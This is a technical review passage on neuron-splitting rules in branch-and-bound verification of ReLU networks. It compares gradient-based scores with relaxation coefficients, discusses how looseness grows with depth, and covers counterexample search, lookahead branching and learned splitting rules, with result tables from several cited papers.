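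It is hard to estimate how many neurons this affects. The worst point minimises the linear bound, so it tends to raise the z values of neurons with negative coefficients. In the first hidden layer this holds exactly for the weighted total: if each neuron's change in z from the centre to the worst point is multiplied by its coefficient on z, the products sum to zero or less. DRG considers only neurons with negative coefficients, so its candidates may be active at the worst point more often than other unstable neurons.

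Bunel and colleagues found a related problem with BaBSR, whose scores are poor guides when they are all close to zero. In that case, they recommend switching to another method, such as random choice with a preference for layers that are not sparse. Li and colleagues describe no such fallback for the gradient version. Repeating the test with derivatives with respect to the neurons' outputs would show how much of the failure comes from these zeros.

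#### A mismatch with the bound

The gradient can also rank neurons badly even when none of its values is small or noisy, because it describes the real network. This happened in the earlier three-neuron example, which has just two hidden layers.

On Wide, the output coefficients and the gradients with respect to outputs agree exactly in the last hidden layer, which has 100 neurons. They can differ for the other 6,144 neurons, all in the two convolutional layers. The difference comes from unstable neurons in later layers, so it should depend on how many there are and how loose their ranges are. It could therefore be larger in a shallow network with hard problems than in a deep network with easy ones. This fits the results, although Li and colleagues do not report the number of unstable neurons.

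#### A bias between layers

Replacing the coefficients with gradients can also shift splits from one layer to another. In the idealised random network used earlier, coefficients can shrink toward the input while gradients keep the same average size. With a lower slope of 1/2, switching to gradients would double the scores in the first hidden layer relative to those in the last on Wide, and quadruple them on Deep. Vanishing gradients would instead lower the first layer's relative scores.

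More splits in the first layer could be harmful in these networks. Each neuron there takes input from a four-by-four patch of pixels in three colours, so at most 48 of its 3,072 possible weights are nonzero. The first layer is therefore the sparsest in all three CIFAR-10 networks, and Bunel and colleagues found that splits in the sparsest layer were often ineffective.

A bias towards late layers can also lead to poor splits. According to Lu and Kumar, a rule is especially likely to repeat a bad choice after a late split if the verifier uses loose ranges for the hidden neurons. The DeepSplit experiment described earlier also showed how much worse a score can perform when it ignores a neuron's effect on later ranges. Henriksen and Lomuscio say that the gradient scores in ReluVal and Neurify ignore this effect.

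Depth may matter for a different reason than the one Li and colleagues propose. Bunel and colleagues bounded smaller and smaller input regions in two ways, either recomputing all the hidden ranges or keeping the old ones. Recomputing gave tighter bounds, and the advantage was greater on a deep ACAS Xu network than on a shallow one. A score that ignores effects on later layers could therefore lose more in a deep network even if its gradients were perfectly stable. The paper does not report the number of splits in each layer, which would show whether the gradient version had such a bias.

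#### Details of the implementation

DRG uses the sign of the coefficient to exclude neurons for which the bound uses the lower line. Li and colleagues do not say whether the gradient version kept that sign or used the sign of the gradient instead, and the choice could change the result. If it used the gradient's sign, it could include neurons whose upper lines do not affect the bound and exclude others that cause much of the error.

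Their test of one-sided scores shows that the choice of neurons matters. But including the lower-line errors made the total time on Wide only about 1.5 times as long, whereas using gradients made it 13 times as long. The sign rule could have contributed to the failure, but that test gives no reason to think the rule caused most of it.

They also do not define the function whose gradient they used; their table calls it only a loss. If the loss depended only on the margin, it would multiply every neuron's derivative by the same factor, which normally leaves the ranking unchanged. But if the loss were zero whenever the real margin is positive, that factor would be zero at every spurious counterexample, and the rule could not rank the neurons. A loss that combined the scores of all ten labels would measure something other than the margin between the two labels in the property.

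### Other comparisons across depth

#### Learned splits on the CIFAR-10 networks

Lu and Kumar trained their learned splitting rule only on the Base network but compared it with BaBSR on all three networks. The table gives the mean number of branches on problems that all the methods solved. The last column uses geometric means, which reduce the influence of outliers.

| Problems | BaBSR | Learned rule | Ratio | Ratio of geometric means |
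|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 579 | 286 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Base, medium | 1,405 | 583 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Base, hard | 2,494 | 995 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Wide | 843 | 387 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Deep | 417 | 209 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The learned rule's advantage grows with problem difficulty on Base, and it is no greater on Deep than on Wide. Neither rule uses concrete gradients, but the results show that a better splitting rule does not necessarily matter more in a deeper network.

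The learned rule also had a safeguard: if its split improved the two new bounds by an average of less than 20% of the largest possible improvement, the verifier tried BaBSR's choice and kept the better of the two. The learned rule still made 93% of the decisions on Base, 95% on Wide and 96% on Deep. A similar check on the gradient version would show whether it failed because of occasional bad choices or consistently poor ones.

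#### Gradient scores in Neurify

Lu and Kumar also compared BaBSR with Neurify. They took the 200 problems that BaBSR solved fastest on an MNIST network, each within a minute, and gave Neurify two minutes per problem on one processor core. Neurify timed out on 183 of them. Bunel and colleagues likewise report that Neurify solved none of their simple MNIST problems within 100 seconds.

The comparison uses the problems that were easiest for BaBSR, which favours BaBSR. BaBSR and Neurify also compute their bounds differently, and Neurify's scores come from gradient bounds over the region instead of a gradient at one point. Still, the network has only two convolutional layers and one hidden fully connected layer, so this is another case in which a gradient-based verifier performed poorly on a fairly shallow network.

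#### Networks from two to twenty layers

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* covers a wider range of depths. It compares two splitting rules, BaBSR and pseudo-impact, in Marabou, a verifier that runs on CPUs. Pseudo-impact estimates how much each neuron affects the sum of infeasibilities, which measures how far the solver's current candidate solution is from satisfying the ReLU equations. For each handwritten-digit network, both rules ran on 500 problems with a limit of 30 minutes per problem.

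| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Solved with BaBSR | Solved with pseudo-impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 370 | 405 |
| 4 | 256 | 281 | 298 |
| 6 | 256 | 248 | 240 |
| 20 | 20 | 183 | 130 |

BaBSR does worse than pseudo-impact on the two shallowest networks and better on the two deepest. The difference at six layers is only eight problems, and the 20-layer network is also much narrower than the others. The trend suggests that a score based on coefficients can perform well in deep networks, but it does not show how a score based on gradients would perform.

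The 20-layer network would be a good place to test whether fading gradients harm a splitting rule. Its layers are so narrow that the estimate for random networks gives a median stretch of 0.29, much lower than for Wide or Deep, so any harm should be easier to detect there.

#### Varying depth alone

Bunel and colleagues built a set of small networks to study one factor at a time. Six of them have between two and seven layers of 25 neurons, with the number of inputs and the true margin held fixed. Running times followed similar trends for almost all the verifiers as the networks changed, so Bunel and colleagues suggest that some problems are hard for every method. They advise caution about generalising because the whole set has only 27 networks. The study compares complete verifiers, so it does not isolate the effect of the splitting score. Running DRG with gradients and with coefficients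 on networks built this way would separate the effect of depth from the effects of width and the difficulty of the property.

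## When relaxation coefficients mislead

Relaxation coefficients describe the linear bound exactly, but the bound can be a poor approximation of the network. Relaxation errors in one layer widen the computed ranges in the next, which loosens the relaxation there too. In a deep network or over a large input region, the coefficients may therefore reflect accumulated error more than the network's behaviour.

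### How loose ranges blur the coefficients

A neuron whose z lies in [1, 3] throughout the region is always active, and one whose z lies in [−3, −1] is always inactive. The table shows their gates when errors in earlier layers widen both computed ranges by the same amount at each end and both neurons use their upper lines.

| Amount added at each end | Range of the active neuron | Its gate | Range of the inactive neuron | Its gate |
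|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 3] | 1 | [−3, −1] | 0 |
| 2 | [−1, 5] | 0.83 | [−5, 1] | 0.17 |
| 10 | [−9, 13] | 0.59 | [−13, 9] | 0.41 |
| 100 | [−99, 103] | 0.51 | [−103, 99] | 0.49 |

The concrete gradient has the correct gates, 1 and 0, at every point of the region. Both relaxation gates approach 1/2 as the ranges widen. The largest possible relaxation error is the same for both neurons in every row. If the relaxation gates are close to 1/2 throughout a network, the coefficients depend mostly on the weights and hardly at all on which neurons are active in the region.

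Loose ranges make it harder to tell good candidates from bad ones by their coefficients, but this does not make the gradient a better guide to splitting. The relaxation treats both neurons as unstable, so splitting either one may still improve the bound. An accurate gradient can fail to reflect that, as it did in the earlier three-neuron network.

### Measurements of looseness against depth

Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification*, measured how bounds change with depth in networks with random weights, five inputs, five outputs and one to six hidden layers of ten neurons. For each network they computed two upper bounds on an output, where lower is tighter. One came from a linear program with the triangle relaxation, and the other from a semidefinite program, a relaxation that requires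 more computation but accounts for dependencies between neurons. They then measured how much a single split improved each bound.

| Hidden layers | Linear bound | Semidefinite bound | Ratio | Gain from one split, linear | Gain from one split, semidefinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.16 | 4.70 | 2 | 30.79% | 1.12% |
| 2 | 46.29 | 2.42 | 19 | 3.03% | 19.94% |
| 3 | 626.96 | 36.29 | 17 | 0.00% | 5.31% |
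| 4 | 5,229.32 | 179.79 | 29 | 0.00% | 6.93% |
| 5 | 37,625.91 | 628.78 | 60 | 0.00% | 10.68% |
| 6 | 326,743.55 | 3,245.41 | 101 | 0.00% | 6.00% |

Part of the linear bound's growth occurs because the outputs of these networks also get larger with depth. If the weights have variance 1, each extra layer of ten neurons multiplies a typical signal by about √5, which compounds to about 56 over five layers. The linear bound grew about 32,000-fold, so most of its growth is looseness. The ratio in the table probably understates the problem, since *(DNN)²* (2026) reports that standard semidefinite relaxations also leave significant gaps.

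Depth had a much clearer effect than the number of inputs. In a separate test with one hidden layer of 100 neurons and normally distributed weights, Anderson and colleagues increased the number of inputs from 5 to 100, and the linear bound stayed between five and eight times the semidefinite bound.

The gains of 0.00% are harder to interpret. Anderson and colleagues derived their splitting score for a single hidden layer and extended it to deeper networks with a substitute for the output weights. They report only the split with the best score, although they could have tried splitting every neuron, since the largest network has just 60 hidden neurons. The result therefore does not show that every split was useless. Random weights are also a harsh test. On the trained five-layer CIFAR-10 network, Li and colleagues' rule finished all 100 problems with an average of eight branches.

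Better slopes cannot remove all of this looseness. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* found that even the best relaxation that treats each neuron separately failed to give tight bounds in any case it tested. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proved that for some functions of several inputs, including convex and monotone ones, no ReLU network that expresses the function allows an exact analysis with such a relaxation. Both results concern bounds computed without splitting.

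#### Trained networks with five and eight layers

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, provide more recent evidence from trained networks. They ran the verifier Marabou on two networks that classify handwritten digits, one with five layers of 100 neurons and one with eight. Both use leaky ReLUs, which output a small fraction of z instead of zero when z is negative. They used the same 100 test images and the same size of pixel change for both networks.

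| Bounds before the first split | Solved, 5 layers | Solved, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 97 of 100 | 33 of 100 |
| DeepPoly plus joint bounds on a few neurons | 100 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| DeepPoly plus joint bounds on nearly all neurons | 40 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The method in the middle row picks two or three neurons from one layer, finds joint linear bounds on them, and solves linear programs to tighten the ranges across the network. It does this only once, before the search starts. The rest of the verifier is the same, so loose initial bounds must explain most of the failures on the eight-layer network. Finding joint bounds for nearly all neurons takes so long that the verifier solves fewer problems than it does without them.

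Two networks are too few to establish a general trend with depth, and the study counts solved problems instead of measuring the looseness directly. It also gives some support to coefficients, because Shmuel and Katz's adapted version of BBPS, the coefficient-based score from GenBaB, picked neurons worth the extra work even with loose bounds.

### Small regions, where the two signals agree

By contrast, when the region is small enough that every neuron is stable, each gate is exactly 0 or 1 in both backward passes, so the coefficients equal the gradient. The linear bound then equals the margin, and there is nothing left to split.

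For neuron splits, gradients and relaxation coefficients can agree even while some neurons are still unstable. The coefficient on a neuron's output depends only on the gates in later layers. If all the remaining unstable neurons are in one layer, every later gate is exact, so the coefficient on each candidate's output equals the gradient with respect to that output. The two can differ only when one unstable neuron feeds into another, directly or through other neurons.

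Input coefficients can differ from the gradient for longer. In the earlier two-neuron example, the margin is 3.6 − max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₂), with z₁ = x₁ + 1.5x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − 2x₂. The margin is lowest at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, where the gradient is −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. The table shows what happens as the box shrinks towards that corner.

| Side of the box | Range of z₁ | Coefficient on x₁ | Coefficient on x₂ |
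|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [−2.5, 2.5] | −1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | [−1.5, 1] | −1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1/2 | [−1, 0.25] | −1.2 | 1.7 |
| 1/3 | [−0.83, 0] | −1 | 2 |

On the full box, the coefficients favour halving x₁. With a side of 1 they rate the inputs equally, and with a side of 1/2 they favour x₂, as the gradient does. At 1/3 both neurons are stable and the two signals are identical. (This property is already proved at a side of 1, but a stricter one with a smaller constant would have the same coefficients.)

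Zhou and colleagues note that the network is also an affine map once every neuron has a fixed state, including those the verifier has fixed by splitting. But if the verifier tunes β for the split neurons, the input coefficients can differ from the gradient even when no relaxation error remains.

The choice between coefficients and gradients matters most near the start of the search, when regions are large, bounds are loosest, and the gradient at one point is least representative of the region.

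### Searching for real counterexamples

To show that a property is false, the verifier must find an input that violates it, and a better bound does not directly provide one. Adversarial attacks usually search with the concrete gradient because it gives the direction in which the real margin falls fastest. The input where the linear bound is lowest may not violate the property in the real network.

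The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It starts at the centre of the region, x₀, and moves every input as far as possible in the direction that should lower the margin:

x₀ − ε × sign(gradient at x₀).

The worst point of a linear bound has the same formula, with the input coefficients in place of the gradient:

x₀ − ε × sign(coefficients).

Both methods therefore test one corner of the box. They differ only when the gradient and the coefficient have different signs for some input.

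Koller and colleagues compared the two approaches on safeNLP. Their version takes the most unsafe point of the zonotope that encloses the outputs, finds the corresponding input, and runs the real network on it. (Their printed formula has the wrong sign and would select the safest point, but their test for a proof uses the correct sign.) Within the first 50 iterations of the search, this method found counterexamples for 647 problems, compared with 257 for FGSM. They describe this as 60.3% more, but it is about 2.5 times as many.

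A network with one input shows how the relaxation can win. Let x lie in [−1, 1] and let the margin be

0.3 + 0.2 max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x − 0.2).

At the centre, x = 0, the last neuron is inactive and the gradient is 0.2, so FGSM moves to x = −1, where the margin is 0.3. The relaxation gives the last neuron a gate of 0.4 because its range is [−1.2, 0.8]. The coefficient on x is therefore 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, and following it leads to x = 1, where the real margin is −0.1. The coefficient includes the last neuron's effect, which the gradient at the centre does not include.

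FGSM is a weak baseline, however, because it takes a single step from a single starting point. Stronger attacks take many small steps and restart from random points. In this example, more steps from the centre would not help, but any start above x = 0.2 would lead to the counterexample. Those starts make up 40% of the range, so five random starts would find it about 92% of the time.

The results of complete verifiers also suggest that a stronger baseline would close most of the gap. On safeNLP, Koller and colleagues' full tool found 652 counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 659 and NeuralSAT 650. According to *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, α,β-CROWN normally runs an adversarial attack before it tries to prove anything. The safeNLP networks have only one hidden layer, which keeps the relaxation fairly tight. Coefficients might not point to real counterexamples as often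 in a deep network.

The relaxation can also help an attack by removing inputs that are provably safe. When Koller and colleagues added this step to their tool, it found 652 counterexamples on safeNLP, up from 575, and 128 on a set of image classifiers, up from 54. A verifier can use this step with either kind of attack.

### Splits that help only in combination

Even a perfect estimate of what one split achieves can lead to a poor search, because the effects of splits do not simply add up. Anderson and colleagues prove that finding the best set of neurons to split is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. The difficulty lies in choosing several neurons together, although their summary refers to choosing "the branching neuron". A verifier can find the best single neuron by solving two linear programs per candidate.

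The smallest case of the construction in the proof has two inputs in [−1, 1], each feeding its own first-layer neuron. A second-layer neuron adds the outputs of these two neurons, and a third-layer neuron passes the sum on as the network's output, which never exceeds 2. The ranges in the proof are deliberately loose: [−2, 2] in the first layer, [−3, 3] in the second and [−2.625, 2.625] in the third. Suppose the output must stay below 2.6, so the margin is 2.6 minus the output.

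| Neurons split | Lower bound on the margin from a linear program |
|---|---|
| None | −0.025 |
| Any one of the four | −0.025 |
| Both first-layer neurons | 0.0375 |

Before any split, the relaxation allows the second-layer neuron to output 3, but the range of the third-layer neuron limits this to 2.625. Splitting one first-layer neuron reduces the 3 to 2.75, which is still above the limit, so the bound does not change. Splitting both reduces it to 2.5, so the bound improves.

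A rule that tries each split separately would find no gain from any of them. Scoring neurons by coefficient times error gives each one a positive score but ranks the third-layer neuron first. After splitting that neuron, no second split could complete the proof, so this scoring rule would need at least three splits instead of two.

#### Looking two splits ahead

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* addresses this problem by simulating pairs of splits:

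1. Shortlist 10 or 15 neurons with a quick score.
2. Simulate a split on each one.
3. In both resulting cases, let the verifier's usual rule choose another neuron, and simulate that split too.
4. Combine the results into one score for the original neuron.

FSB corresponds to stopping after one simulated split. In Marabou, the lookahead score counts how many unstable neurons become stable. If a split stabilises *a* neurons on one side and *b* on the other, it scores *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1), which favours balanced splits. Stabilising five neurons on each side scores 2.3, while stabilising nine on one side and one on the other scores 0.8. The simulations take time, so Marabou uses them only for the top five levels of the search and then returns to its usual rule.

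The table shows how many problems Marabou solved with and without lookahead, again with a limit of 30 minutes each.

| Problems | Total | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural activation patterns | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| Networks used in computer systems | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| Handwritten digits, four networks | 2,000 | 1,082 | 1,101 | 1,073 | 1,083 |

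The paper's headline figure of 57% comes from the increase from 30 to 47, but that increase depends on the settings. With lookahead at four, six or eight levels instead of five, BaBSR solved only 36 of these problems. Lookahead also slows down easy problems. It increased the time for one from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, although it reduced the time for a hard one from 538 to 66 seconds.

In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved only two more problems than FSB across six networks. It cut the average time on problems that required branch and bound by 8 to 22%. (The paper lists speedups of 15 to 24%, which do not match its average times.) Looking two splits ahead therefore improves only a little on FSB, which looks one split ahead. The shortlist also comes from BaBSR, so lookahead supplements relaxation coefficients instead of replacing them.

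#### Learning from earlier searches

Swisa and Katz use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train a program to predict the long-term effect of a split. For each neuron, the program receives the range of z, whether the neuron is fixed, and the scores from several existing rules, including BaBSR. It imitates those rules for 5,000 splits and then learns from its own choices for 40,000, which takes about two hours. They train it on about 5% of the problems and test it on the rest.

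The penalty for a split is the number of further splits it leads to, divided by the largest number possible. With k unfixed neurons, that maximum is 2ᵏ − 1, so penalties are tiny near the top of a search. If 100 neurons are unfixed, a split that leads to a million more gets a penalty of about 10⁻²⁴, almost the same as a perfect split. The program may therefore learn little from the results of its own splits about the early choices that matter most. In the experiments, every rule used pseudo-impact for the first three levels of splits.

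| Rule | Timeouts, safety properties | Average time | Timeouts, robustness | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rule | 23 of 170 | 693 s | 122 of 2,970 | 328 s |
| BaBSR | 25 of 170 | 776 s | 176 of 2,970 | 377 s |
| Polarity | 27 of 170 | 771 s | 144 of 2,970 | 349 s |
| Pseudo-impact | 63 of 170 | 1,347 s | 563 of 2,970 | 750 s |

Polarity ranks neurons by how balanced their range is around zero and does not estimate sensitivity. It still performed about as well as BaBSR on the safety properties and better on robustness, which suggests that coefficients add little on these small ACAS Xu networks. The learned rule had the fewest timeouts in both tests, though by only two problems on the safety properties. The abstract also reports that the learned rule needed fewer solver iterations, but on the safety properties it averaged about 8% more than BaBSR.

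### Gradient attributions in a recurrent network

Errors can build up similarly in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and feed their hidden values into the next step. A longer sequence therefore acts like a deeper network. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) use gradients instead of coefficients to choose neuron splits for these networks.

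The verifier uses a form of SHAP, a method that divides a network's output among the values that contributed to it. This form computes gradients with randomly perturbed inputs, so it should depend less on a single point than an ordinary gradient does. The verifier ranks the unstable neurons by the size of their contribution, keeps the top five, and splits those from the earliest steps first, because those splits can tighten the bounds at every later step.

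Unlike the coefficient-based rules, this ranking measures a neuron's contribution to the correct label's score rather than to the margin over a rival label. It also does not multiply that contribution by the relaxation error, so it can favour an influential neuron whose relaxation is already tight.

At sequence length 8, splitting still recovered proofs for 32 of the 50 samples that the initial bounds had failed to verify, for ReLU networks with 64 hidden neurons on CIFAR-10 images. At length 32, it recovered only 12 of 50. Lin and Hong attribute the decline to their fixed limit on splits, which removes a smaller share of the error in a longer sequence. Less reliable gradients could also contribute, but the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

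Lin and Hong compared their method only with a verifier that makes no splits, not with one that chooses neurons by relaxation coefficients or at random. The results therefore show that splitting is useful, but not that gradients are a good way to choose splits. Their backward pass already computes a coefficient for every hidden neuron at every step, so they could have tested a coefficient-based ranking with almost no extra computation.
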